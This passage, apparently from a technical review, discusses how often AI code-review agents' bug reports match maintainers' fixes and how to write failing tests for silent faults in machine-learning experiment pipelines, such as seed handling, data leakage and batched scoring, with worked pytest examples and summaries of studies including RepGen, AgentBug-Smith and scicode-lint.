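The agents scored about 7%. By the same estimate, 21% to 27% of their findings would match a fix within ten years. If 85% of the findings are real, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the real bugs unfixed for at least ten years. The long-range figures are uncertain, because curves that fit the 18 months of data about equally well imply anywhere from 13,000 to 748,000 eventual fixes.

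An unfixed bug can still be important. The maintainers may lack the time to fix it or may not know about it, which is especially likely if the fault is silent. The researchers argue that if time were the only obstacle, the fixed and unfixed bugs would be of the same kinds, but they differ. That argument does not rule out that the maintainers were unaware of the unfixed bugs, since people may notice some kinds of bug more easily than others.

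### Different kinds of defect

Agents more often report a mistake in a particular line, while maintainers more often fix something that is missing. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Kind of defect | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Empty, zero or missing value not handled | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Faulty text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
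| Supported kind of input not handled | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The mistake in `average_loss` belongs in the first row because a reader can suspect it from one line of code. Spotting that the code doesn't handle some kind of input requires knowing that the project is meant to support it.

Agents also tend to find the same bugs as each other. For a typical kind of defect, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. Keeping only the findings that all ten runs reported raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5%, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a bug matters to maintainers.

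Reviews of proposed changes show a similar gap. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated review tools with human reviewers. Each tool's comments led to fixes for only 20% to 32% of the issues that people had raised, yet the researchers judged 84% of a sample of 92 comments useful. The tools commented more than people did on unusual inputs and tests, and less on design, documentation and maintainability.

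### Why a correct test can still be unwelcome

A valid test shows that something goes wrong, but not how often or for whom. Someone still has to decide how serious the bug is, fix it, check that the fix breaks nothing else, and maintain the new test.

In autumn 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep reported a security bug in FFmpeg, a program for playing and converting video that volunteers largely maintain. The bug was in code for decoding video from a 1995 game. According to the news site It's FOSS, the maintainers called the report "CVE slop", after the public catalogue of security flaws, and objected to a very rich company searching volunteers' code without supplying fixes. The bug was real, and they patched it. A bug in an obscure format may still be dangerous, because an attacker might send such a file to anyone whose player can open it.

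Reporters also misjudge severity. According to *security bugs* in the Linux kernel documentation, most bugs that reach the security team are ordinary bugs that the sender mistook for security problems. These reports take up the attention of people whose job is to handle emergencies.

Ranking the findings can help. In the property-testing study by Maaz and colleagues, only 32% of the sampled reports were both valid and worth sending to maintainers, although each had a failing test. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.1 score all 984 reports out of 15. They judged 17 of the 21 reports with full marks, or 81%, to be both valid and worth sending. The top-scoring group was small, and the researchers made these judgments rather than the maintainers.

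### What a strict test requirement discards

A team could tell its reviewer to report nothing without a failing test. This would remove many false reports, but also some real defects.

A race is a defect in which two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which acts first. A test for one may pass hundreds of times before it fails. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026), a paper on reproducing races, notes that repeated runs without a failure only put an upper limit on how often the race occurs. If none of *n* independent runs fails, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so after 300 clean runs the test could still fail almost once in every 100 runs. The paper's tool, Chronos, makes a race repeatable by holding one operation at a chosen point, but someone has to describe the race to it first.

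Missing requirements and design faults are hard to test because there is often no wrong output to check. To build their benchmark, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues started with 1,313 comments from human reviewers. A model classified 595 as describing a checkable problem and wrote working tests for 481 of those. A last check kept the 234 tests whose problems a coding agent could fix. Only 42 of these tests run the code. The other 192 inspect the source text, for example to see whether it contains a field type that the reviewer had asked for.

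Many of the discarded comments were questions or thanks, so these numbers do not measure the share of defects that a test can show. Some of the text searches could probably have been real tests. For example, one reviewer worried that a database field was too short, and a test that saved a long value in it might have shown the problem.

Other defects need a graphics card, an old operating system or a private dataset that the reviewer doesn't have. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 confirmed security flaws. They tried to trigger each one in the code from before the flaw was introduced, the code with the flaw and the repaired code. Automatic checks were enough for 217. The other 48 (18%) needed human judgement, in some cases because they involved race conditions or would not run fully on old versions or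 platforms. The share needing human judgement could be higher among newly suspected flaws, since people may be more likely to confirm a flaw they can demonstrate.

*PROBE* gives a similar figure for ordinary bugs. About 21% of the bugs that maintainers fixed appear only in a particular environment, under particular timing or load, or when a person looks at the output. Many of these can be tested with the right equipment, but a simple test with one chosen input would miss them. Only 10% of the agents' findings were of this sort, so a strict rule would reject a smaller share of findings from today's agents than from a reviewer that found the bugs maintainers fix.

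### The case for the strict rule

The main argument for the rule is that readers' time is scarce and most untested reports are wrong. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 reports, only about 2% of those without a test from AnyPoC were real. Tarreau drafted the Linux kernel's rules on AI-assisted reports for the same reason, and under those rules a report should include a thoroughly tested way to reproduce the bug, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

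*PROBE* ran the test-based agent from Maaz and colleagues on its ten Python projects, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The results give a rough idea of the trade-off between precision and coverage. The agent reported 97 bugs, and 15.5% of them matched a fix, compared with 6.7% of the 1,412 findings from the paper's own file-by-file audit. But the agent found only 0.9% of the maintainers' bugs, while the audit found 6.1%. The agent's higher precision may come partly from reporting less, because the agents that audited each project in one session also reported few findings, and a larger share of those findings matched fixes.

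A test requirement would also make reviewers run the code, which they seldom do otherwise. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave review agents 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had found during review or afterwards. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments for 71.9% of the changes. This recall is much higher than in whole-project audits, presumably in large part because the change narrows where the agent has to look.

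Across all models, agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns and spent 75% reading and searching. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%, so they rarely failed because they hadn't found the right file. Running code sometimes revealed the bug. For yt-dlp, a video downloader, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the code that reads them, and found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

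Agents that review code only by reading it can wrongly accept the author's account of what it does. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a comment and the author's description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did not implement it. Every model approved the faulty line. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. An author's description is a good source for a test's expected value, but it is poor evidence that the code produces that value. A test based on the Selenium description would probably have failed and exposed the bug.

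### The case for a second list

The alternative is to report untested suspicions separately, below the findings that have a test. This distinguishes suspicions that nobody could test from those that are not bugs, while a strict rule treats both the same. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that searched 14 projects for security flaws and recorded the two separately. Of 2,125 findings, it rejected 1,099 and left 382 with an argument from the code but no evidence from running it. Those 382 are 37% of the findings it did not reject. Some may be wrong, but further testing could still settle them.

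A second list, for suspicions without tests, may also improve the tests. A reviewer that must attach a test to every suspicion has a reason to contrive one. With a second list, it can stop trying to write a test and still report the suspicion. The Linux kernel documentation already allows for such reports and includes a request that people say when they could not reproduce a bug.

The second list could fill up with findings that were merely too much trouble to test. The instructions for the *PROBE* judges guard against this. A judge may confirm a bug by reasoning alone only if a proof of concept is infeasible, not just inconvenient, for example because it depends on timing or on a network the judge cannot reach. The judge must then explain the obstacle and mark its confidence as low.

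The list also has to be in a useful order, and models are fairly good at that. In the study of 1,000 changes, Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, and the first three included about four fifths of the known bugs it caught. Every change in that study contained a bug, so the order may be less reliable on a list made up mostly of false suspicions.

None of these studies compares the two policies. The strict rule seems better for a public project whose volunteers receive reports from strangers, because each false report takes time from people who did not ask for it. A team about to publish a result from its own code has more to lose from a missed defect, and some faults in experiments don't show up in any test. Such a team would do better to keep a short second list of suspected defects without tests, noting why each has no test and what machine, data or answer from the author would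 settle the matter.

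## How can a fault in an experiment pipeline be made to fail a test?

A reviewer can write a failing test for a silent fault without knowing what the experiment's result should be. The test can check a narrower property that correct code must satisfy, such as that no test item also appears in the training data. It also needs an input that makes the faulty code violate that property.

### What makes experiment code different

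A pipeline with a serious bug usually still produces a believable number, so no user complains. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites the Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet, in which a formula left five countries out of an average and distorted an economic finding that influenced austerity policies.

People run experiments because they don't know the answer, so they have no expected value for the final result. Training is also random, so two runs of the same correct code can give different scores. A full run may take days on expensive hardware, and few reviewers have the time and money to do one for every suspected fault.

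Finally, the intended method may appear only in the paper that describes the experiment. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real disagreements between papers and their code. Even the best models found fewer than half of them, and withholding the paper lowered the models' scores by an average of 19 percentage points. In one case, the paper's formula multiplies a layer's input by one learned number and adds another, but the code first maps both numbers into the range from 0 to 1. If the learned numbers are 2 and 3 and the input is 1, the formula gives 5 and the code gives about 1.83. A reviewer who saw only the code would have no reason to expect 5. A test that expects 5 would fail and show that the code and the paper disagree, but the mistake could be in either, since researchers sometimes simplify a description or change the code after writing the paper.

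### The scicode-lint catalogue

scicode-lint is a tool that checks scientific Python code for 66 patterns of faulty method. Large models wrote a question about each pattern in advance, and a small model that fits on one graphics card answers all 66 for each file. The catalogue has 19 patterns about training AI models, 12 about using trained ones, 10 about numerical calculation, 11 about performance and 14 about reproducibility. Some of these are not silent faults, because they only make the code slow or stop it from running on a different computer. Others can change a published result without any warning.

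scicode-lint reports its suspicions in prose, and many of them are wrong. Samsonau ran it on code from 35 published papers that had played no part in refining the questions, and a larger model judged 54% of the findings valid. On an earlier set of papers the figure was 62%, but only 5 of the 21 most severe findings were valid. That group includes leaked test data and mistakes in the training loop, which are also the faults for which a failing test would be most useful.

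One valid finding concerned a vocoder, a program that generates speech audio. Its script accepts a `--random-state` option, which should set the seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. The script never uses the value. A researcher who reruns it with the same seed therefore gets a different split of the data into training and test sets, with no sign of why.

### Properties that must hold

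The vocoder's seed option implies that the same seed should give the same split, which a test can check. Suppose the script is `preprocess.py` and it writes the names of the test files to `test_files.txt`.

```python
def split(seed):
    subprocess.run([sys.executable, "preprocess.py",
                    "--random-state", str(seed)], check=True)
    return Path("test_files.txt").read_text()

def test_random_state_controls_the_split():
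    assert split(7) == split(7)
    assert split(7) != split(8)
```

The first assertion fails on the vocoder's code because every run makes a new split. The second catches a script that replaces the user's seed with a fixed one and so always makes the same split. The test compares splits instead of trained models because graphics processors (GPUs) may add numbers in a different order on each run, so two models can differ slightly even when the seed works.

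The dataset must be large enough that two unseeded splits are unlikely to match by chance. If the script held out one file from a total of ten, the splits would match a tenth of the time, and the first assertion would pass despite the fault. With ten files held out of a hundred, the chance of a match is about one in 17 trillion.

Another of Samsonau's findings came from a forecasting project that cuts one long series of measurements into overlapping windows, then divides the windows between training and testing. The property to test is that the two sets share no measurements.

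```python
def test_windows_do_not_share_measurements():
    series = np.arange(100)
    train, test = make_windows(series)
    assert not set(train.ravel()) & set(test.ravel())
```

The series is the numbers 0 to 99, so each value identifies its own position. If the windows are ten steps long and start one step apart, and the first 73 go to training, then steps 73 to 81 appear in both sets and the test fails. The reviewer still has to check what the project intended. A forecasting model may legitimately use old measurements as the history for a new prediction. The test should then compare only the values that the model has to predict.

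### Two implementations that must agree

Many pipelines score one batch of data at a time and then average the batch scores. This gives the wrong answer if the last batch is smaller than the others. A reviewer can compare the project's scoring function with the one in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library.

```python
def test_batched_accuracy_matches_scikit_learn():
    labels = np.array([0, 1, 1, 0, 1])
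    predictions = np.array([0, 1, 1, 0, 0])
    expected = accuracy_score(labels, predictions)
    result = batched_accuracy(labels, predictions, batch_size=4)
    assert result == pytest.approx(expected)
```

Four of the five predictions are right, so scikit-learn returns 0.8. The faulty function gives the first batch a score of 1 and the second, which has only one item, a score of 0. It then returns the average, 0.5.

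*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models too large to train on one GPU. Programmers divide the work among many GPUs, and the code that does this is a common source of silent faults. TTrace takes a smaller version of the model and runs one training step on a single GPU and one on several, with the same data and starting parameters. It then compares the two runs' internal values layer by layer.

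The two runs never match exactly, because computers round their results and the runs do the arithmetic in different orders. To estimate how large a difference rounding can cause, TTrace repeats the single-GPU run with inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error and measures how far the later values move. It reports any larger difference between the two runs as a possible bug. TTrace detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

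### Changes to the input with a predictable effect

Sometimes a reviewer doesn't know what the output should be but knows how a change in the input should affect it. A test can check for that effect, which software researchers call metamorphic testing. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Fang, 2025) reports 31 new bugs found this way in deep-learning frameworks, 27 of which developers confirmed.

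Pipelines often rescale data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Both should be calculated from the training data alone, and the scicode-lint catalogue has an entry for code that calculates them from the training and test data together. In a correct pipeline, changing a test value does not change the rescaled training data.

```python
def test_test_data_does_not_change_training_data():
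    train = np.array([1.0, 2.0, 3.0])
    first, _ = normalize(train, np.array([4.0]))
    second, _ = normalize(train, np.array([400.0]))
    assert np.array_equal(first, second)
```

The faulty code subtracts a mean of 2.5 in the first call and 101.5 in the second, so the test fails. The reviewer does not have to work out the correct rescaled values.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) used a similar test to find a real fault in GCViT, an image model in the popular library timm. A model's prediction for one image should not depend on which other images it processes at the same time. The tool replaces the first item in a batch with a copy of the second, then checks that the outputs for all the other items stay the same. Those outputs changed when the tool tested GCViT.

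GCViT cuts each image into windows and combines each window with a summary of the whole image. For images A and B with two windows each, the windows are in the order A, A, B, B. The code repeated the summaries in the order A, B, A, B, so one window of each image got the other image's summary. Nothing crashed, and the loss and accuracy curves looked normal.

Many programmers test a new model by checking that it can memorise a single batch. This check is poor at finding faults like this one, because a model can mix up its images and still learn. The check caught none of the 94 similar faults that Gwardys planted in other models.

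### Small cases worked out by hand

The padding test from the first section uses an input small enough to work out by hand, and a training loop can be tested the same way. A gradient is a number that determines how far and in which direction a training step changes a parameter. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous one unless the program resets it. Forgetting the reset is a well-known fault that raises no error, but a test with one parameter and two training steps is enough to expose it.

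```python
def test_two_training_steps():
    w = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)
    optimizer = torch.optim.SGD([w], lr=0.1)
    train(lambda: w**2 / 2, optimizer, steps=2)
    assert w.item() == pytest.approx(0.81)
```

For the loss *w*²/2, the gradient is *w*, and each step subtracts a tenth of it, so the parameter should go from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81. Without the gradient reset, the second step uses a gradient of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the parameter ends at 0.71. A test with only one step would miss the fault, because both versions give 0.9.

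The value to check can also come from the middle of the pipeline. In the library x-transformers, a cleaning step was meant to replace the marker −100 with 0 before the data reached the neural network, but the network received the original data. In *RepGen*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) describe a script that their system wrote to reproduce this bug. The script captures the network's input and compares it with the cleaned data. For the row 1, −100, 3, 4, the input should be 1, 0, 3, 4, and the script fails because the −100 is still there.

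Statistical models are often too complicated to work out by hand, but a reviewer can choose the answer first and generate data that fit it. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that estimates how many microorganisms a liquid contains. A scientist dilutes the liquid repeatedly and records which samples show growth. To test the model, a reviewer can pick a concentration, simulate which samples would show growth, and check that the model's estimate is close to the chosen concentration.

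All these tests can cover data loading, splitting, training loops and scoring as well as the model. This matters because most silent faults seem to lie outside the model. Gwardys examined nine silent PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow and 18 silent training errors from another study. A tool that tests only the model could have caught three from each group.

### A leakage test with numbers

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training and makes the test score too high. A simple cause is that some items are in both the training set and the test set. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets, are near-copies of training images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used a broader definition and put the CIFAR-10 figure at about 8%. Most models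 classified 99% to 100% of those images correctly.

Leakage is hard to see in the normal score because nobody knows what the score would be without it. The reviewer can replace the real labels with random ones, for which the score without leakage is known. A hash function assigns each item to one of ten classes. It turns data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data.

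```python
def random_label(item, salt=b"1"):
    digest = hashlib.sha256(salt + item.tobytes()).digest()
    return int.from_bytes(digest, "big") % 10

def test_random_labels_stay_at_chance():
    accuracy = run_pipeline(relabel=random_label)  # 10,000 test items
    assert accuracy <= 0.109
```

Copies of an item get the same label wherever they are, while the labels of different items have nothing to do with each other. A model trained on these labels can learn nothing useful about new items, so it should get about one in ten right. (*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, gives the general rule that accuracy with *k* random classes should be no more than 1/*k*.) The accuracy varies a little by luck. Its standard deviation is

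√(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. The test fails above 10.9%, which is three standard deviations over chance.

Now suppose that 5% of the test items are also in the training data and that the model memorises them. It gets all of those right and a tenth of the others, so its expected accuracy is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%.

That is 15 standard deviations above chance, so the test is practically certain to fail. If only 1% of the items were copies, the expected accuracy would be 10.9%, and the test would fail about half the time. With 2% copies, it would be 11.8%, and the test would almost always fail.

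These numbers assume, among other things, that the model memorises the copies. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) found that ordinary neural networks can fit random labels perfectly, but only after several passes through the data. If the model in the 5% example memorised only a fifth of the copies, its expected accuracy would fall to 10.9%. The reviewer can check for memorisation by deliberately adding 500 of the test items to the training data. If the accuracy doesn't rise to about 14.5%, the test can't detect a leak of that size.

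The test items must also be distinct. If the test set held four copies each of 2,500 items, the standard deviation would double to 0.6 points, and a pipeline with no leak would score above 10.9% about 7% of the time.

This test detects only exact copies, because changing one pixel changes the hash. The CIFAR duplicates were mostly near-copies, which the reviewer could catch by hashing a tiny, coarse version of each image, so that most near-copies have the same hash. But unrelated images that look alike at that size, such as two plain white ones, would also match, so the reviewer would have to look at the matches before reporting a leak.

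Hashing the content is better than the more familiar method of shuffling the labels for finding items that appear in both the training and test sets. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who reuse published AI models, recommends shuffling the training labels, retraining, and checking that performance falls to chance. This can reveal some errors in training or evaluation, but it misses copied items. After the shuffle, the training copy of an image has a random label while the test copy keeps its real one, so memorising the training copy doesn't help the model label the test copy.

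Testing a pipeline on random labels cannot reveal every kind of leak. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, planted leaks in simulated medical data with random outcomes. When a leaked column contained information about the outcome itself, a test for better-than-chance performance detected the leak 92% to 100% of the time. When the column instead contained a measurement from the future, the test reported a leak no more often than on clean data. A future measurement improves performance only if it is related to the outcome, and randomizing the outcome removes that relation.

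For the same reason, the test would miss the rescaling fault, which leaks test data but no labels. The random labels must also be swapped in before any other step, or the test will miss columns that the pipeline calculates from the labels.

### False alarms, seeds and tolerances

A correct pipeline will occasionally fail the leakage test by chance. The probability of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 0.13%. For twenty independent tests of this kind, the probability that at least one fails is

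1 − (1 − 0.00135)²⁰ ≈ 2.7%.

A team that runs many such tests can use a higher threshold. At four standard deviations, or 11.2%, the probability that any of the twenty tests fails by chance is about 0.06%, and each test would still catch a 5% leak. The reviewer can also repeat a failed test with a different `salt`, which gives every item a new random label. The test will fail again if the leak is real, but almost never if the first failure was due to chance.

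Faster versions of the test can give more false alarms than their thresholds should allow. For example, a reviewer might train the model once and compare its predictions with many random shuffles of the labels. Korkmaz set such a test to give false alarms 5% of the time and found rates from 6% to 10.5%. Retraining the model for each shuffle avoids the problem.

Fixing the random seed makes a test repeatable, so whoever receives it sees the same failure as the reviewer. But the test then shows only one of many possible outcomes. A reviewer that tries twenty seeds and submits the one that fails has in effect run twenty tests, so it should choose the seeds in advance and report every result. Researchers face the same problem in their experiments. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) argues that relying on one fixed seed for replicability is risky, and reports risky uses of seeds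 in more than half of 85 language-processing papers.

Repeated runs can miss rare failures in randomized tests, just as they can miss failures caused by races. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) points out that a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs.

Well-designed statistical tests can still be stable enough to use. Jarma and colleagues turned 17 properties of statistical models into tests, and 14 of them could in theory pass on one run and fail on the next. They ran 123 tests 200 times each, and only six gave mixed results, all on complex models.

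Testing a pipeline's final score is much harder than testing the suspicious function directly, which may take a second, because the score varies from run to run. In *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021), scores had a standard deviation of 0.2% to 0.51% even though the researchers had controlled the sources of randomness. Suppose a suspected fault lowers accuracy by one point, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs. If the reviewer trains each version of the code *n* times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/*n*). If the test fails only when the difference exceeds three of these standard deviations, the reviewer needs about 11 runs of each version to detect the fault 95% of the time.

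Yao, Nimje and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks*, set tolerances automatically. Their tool runs a pipeline 30 times with different seeds and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each result *X*. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

P(|*X* − μ| ≥ *k*σ) ≤ 1/*k*².

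For 99% confidence, *k* is 10, so a result can be almost ten standard deviations from the mean and still pass. Such wide tolerances prevent false alarms but let more faults through. When the researchers raised the confidence level from 50% to 99.9%, the tests passed on unchanged code in almost 100% of runs, up from 97%, but caught 71% of planted faults, down from 82%. The expected values come from the pipeline's current results, so these tests also miss any fault already there.

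Tests that compare two runs of the same model need a tolerance for rounding, and no single value suits every model. In Gwardys's study, LowFormer, a correct model, failed the batch test because of a relative difference of 0.00017. The difference disappeared when Gwardys turned off the GPU's faster, less precise arithmetic. In another model, a planted fault changed the outputs by only 0.0000025. A tolerance wide enough to pass LowFormer would miss that fault, so torchtest2 now repeats a suspicious comparison with more precise arithmetic.

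### Scaled-down runs

To save time, reviewers usually test a pipeline with a smaller model, less data or fewer steps, and any of these can hide a fault. One bug in Megatron-LM gave the model the wrong representations of some words, but only when the program split the calculations within each layer among several GPUs, so a test on one GPU would miss it. A short run on several GPUs would trigger the bug but might not reveal it, because the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. TTrace needs only one step to detect the bug because it checks values inside the model.

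Skipping training altogether can also hide a fault. Some models give nearly the same output for every input until they have been trained a little. In such models, Gwardys planted a fault that made each output depend on the rest of the batch, but swapping the inputs did not change the outputs. torchtest2 now trains these models for one step and repeats the comparison.

Scaling down can also create a failure that the full pipeline doesn't have. The image model DINOv2 divides images into squares 14 pixels wide. Gwardys tested it on images 64 pixels wide, where four squares cover 56 pixels and the last 8 never reach the model. torchtest2 reported that the model was ignoring part of its input, but an image 70 pixels wide would have had no leftover pixels. For another model, RWKV, the reduced settings caused an error.

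Running a scaled-down test on a candidate fix helps here too. If the fixed version also fails, the small settings may be the cause. The reviewer can also run the test on a version with an obvious fault of the same kind. If that version passes, the test is too small to detect such faults.

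## How well does this work on experiment code?

In published tests, one system reproduced 80% of a set of deep-learning bugs, while another reproduced at most 28% of bugs in the software around language-model agents. Much of the gap seems to come from how the researchers chose the bugs and whether old software would still install. Both systems started from a user's report, so neither result shows how well a reviewer would do with a silent fault that nobody has noticed.

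### RepGen and reported deep-learning bugs

In *Imitation Game*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2025) tested RepGen on 106 bugs from 16 open-source deep-learning projects. They kept a bug only if they could reproduce it by hand within an hour.

RepGen searches the repository for code related to the bug report, particularly the training loop and its dependencies. A model then rewrites the report as observed behaviour, expected behaviour and steps, makes a plan, and writes a script. RepGen checks the script's syntax, uses a standard tool to look for mistakes such as missing imports, and has a model judge whether the script is relevant. Finally, instead of running the script, RepGen has a model predict its output and compare that with the reported symptoms. After five failed attempts, RepGen starts again with code from another part of the project.

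A bug in the x-transformers library crashed the program when a user turned on two settings together. The user's sample code was incomplete. The standard tool caught missing imports in RepGen's first script. The second script had the imports but did not turn on both settings, and the model detected that the reported symptom was missing. The next version reproduced the crash. The process took about five minutes.

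RepGen reproduced 85 of the 106 bugs (80.19%) using small models with seven billion parameters. The baselines were eight language models, each prompted in three ways. The best result among them was 60.38%, from DeepSeek-R1, which is about a hundred times larger than RepGen's models. But the baselines did not have access to the repository. When DeepSeek-R1 received the code that RepGen had found, its plan and some of its checks, it reached 73%, so access to the code explains part of RepGen's advantage. Without this help, DeepSeek-R1 still reproduced 14 bugs that RepGen missed, so the two together covered 99 of the 106. The evaluation did not include a general coding agent such as OpenHands.

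It is hard to tell which parts of RepGen matter. Without the planning step, RepGen reproduced only 22% of the bugs, while the small coding model it uses reproduced 25% to 33% on its own. Removing a part therefore probably broke the rest of RepGen as well.

### How the researchers judged a reproduction

For a crash, the script's error had to match the report in type, main details and the stage at which it occurred. For a silent bug, the researchers ran the script five times with different random seeds and averaged the measure the user had reported, such as accuracy or loss. The average had to be within 5% of the reported value, and the script had to show the same kind of failure.

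A 5% margin is wide for a silent fault. If a user reports that a model reaches 88% accuracy when it should reach 91%, the margin runs from 83.6% to 92.4%, so a script with no fault could fall inside it. Checking for the same kind of failure might rule this out, but that takes judgement. Running each script on the developers' fixed code would be a stronger check, but the criterion does not require it.

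Shah and colleagues give no separate success rate for silent bugs, so crashes may make up most of the 80%. A reviewer that suspects a new bug would also have no reported accuracy to compare with.

The version of RepGen that the researchers later released can run its script and have a model assess the output. For the other x-transformers bug, in which the marker −100 reached the neural network, the model correctly attributed the error to the script's own comparison and not to an unrelated crash. But Shah and colleagues warn that the model can misread a script's output, particularly for silent bugs.

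The 21 bugs that RepGen missed mostly depended on something outside the code. Ten involved a changed or incompatible library, six needed particular data, and five needed particular hardware or settings, such as training on two machines at once. With GPT-4.1 in place of the small models, RepGen reproduced eight more, but only one of the six that needed particular data.

People can often get around missing data by generating artificial data that resembles the original. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, lists this as one of ten useful steps. In that study, people reproduced 148 of 165 bugs by hand. In later papers, the researchers write that people can reproduce only about 3% of deep-learning bugs, but that figure must measure something else.

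### Why AgentBug-Smith reproduced so few

A harness is the software around a language model that manages its prompts, memory and tools. Researchers who test an agent run it through a harness, so a bug there can distort their results.

In *AgentBug-Smith*, Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 225 harness bugs from public issues. Their system of the same name reproduced 63 (28%) with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 45 and 46 with two other models. The best existing system reproduced 31.

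AgentBug-Smith first builds an environment that can run the project, then writes a test. The test may replace the language model and the network with stand-ins, but it must call the real function that contains the bug.

| | RepGen | AgentBug-Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 106 that people had already reproduced | 225 that nobody had checked in this way |
| Model sees the developers' fix | no | yes |
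| Success means | the output matches the report | the test is fail-to-pass |
| Best result | 80% | 28% |

The choice of bugs probably matters most. RepGen's one-hour limit would have removed many bugs whose software is hard to install, and installation was AgentBug-Smith's main problem. With DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentBug-Smith built a working environment for only 93 of the 225 bugs. It reproduced 63 of those 93 (68%), although seeing the fix must have helped. Of its 162 failures, 128 came from the environment alone, 21 from the test alone and 13 from both. The stricter definition of success may also have lowered the score, but neither study measured how much each difference contributed.

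The environment and the test can both be wrong, as happened with a bug in AgentScope, a framework for building agents. AgentScope crashed when it lost its connection to a companion program. AgentBug-Smith made 25 attempts to repair its test, which kept failing even with the developers' fix applied. The environment was loading a separately installed copy of AgentScope instead of the repaired source code, and the test was checking the wrong thing. The test worked when AgentBug-Smith changed both at once.

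The tests that met the criterion were reliable. The three models together reproduced 75 bugs, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 74 of the tests showed the reported failure.

A team that asks for a review of its current pipeline usually already has a working environment, so 28% may be too pessimistic in that case. The reviewer would still need access to the same data and hardware.

Models can also help find silent faults that nobody has reported, at least in widely used libraries. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes TransFuzz, which takes patterns from known bugs and looks for similar bugs in other functions. It found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, including 14 where a feature did not work as expected, 7 wrong messages and 4 wrong outputs. Library functions usually have documentation of their intended behavior, which makes the oracle easier to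 find than in a one-off research pipeline.

### An auditor for scientific code

In November 2026, Dong, an independent researcher, tested an auditor on scientific code, data and reported results. The auditor is a language model that writes its findings in prose and does not produce tests, so the study measures how well a model notices faults but not how well it can demonstrate them. An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the experiments under Dong's direction, and no person rated any of the findings.

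The code came from SciCode, which divides research problems into steps and has tests written by scientists. A small model wrote solutions, of which 81 failed the tests and 150 passed. The auditor read each solution eight times without seeing the tests, and flagged it if it found a serious problem in any reading. It flagged 72.8% of the solutions that failed and 36.0% of those that passed. Some solutions may have been wrongly failed or passed, since SciCode's tests contain errors.

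In a single reading, the auditor flagged 61.7% of the defective solutions and 19.8% of the correct ones. If 20 of 100 solutions were defective, one reading would flag about 12 of those and 16 of the correct ones, so 44% of the flagged solutions would be defective. Eight readings would find more of the defects, flagging about 15 defective solutions and 29 correct ones, but only 34% of the flagged solutions would then be defective.

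The auditor also needed to be told clearly what the code was for. In an earlier run, the task description gave the whole research problem, but each solution covered only one step. The auditor flagged 69% of the correct solutions, sometimes because they did not solve the whole problem. Naming the step in the description nearly halved that rate, but it also lowered the share of defective solutions flagged from 88% to 73%.

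Running the code could filter out some of these false alarms. Dong tried something similar on ordinary Python functions, where the auditor had flagged 20 of 150 correct solutions. A second model extracted the supposedly problematic inputs from the findings, and Dong ran the solution and a reference program on each one. The two programs disagreed in 2 of the 20 cases and agreed on every input in 9. The findings in the other 9 gave no valid input to try. A reviewer required to supply a failing test would have had trouble producing one for most of the 20.

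### Checking reported results and data

For the second experiment, Dong built a small set of files around each of 74 correct programs. The set included the program's inputs, a log of its run, a results file and a short report that gave the source of every number. Dong then made a faulty copy of each set. In 49 copies the files disagreed, for example because two digits in the report were swapped. The other 25 were consistent fabrications, in which the log, the results and the report all contained the same wrong number.

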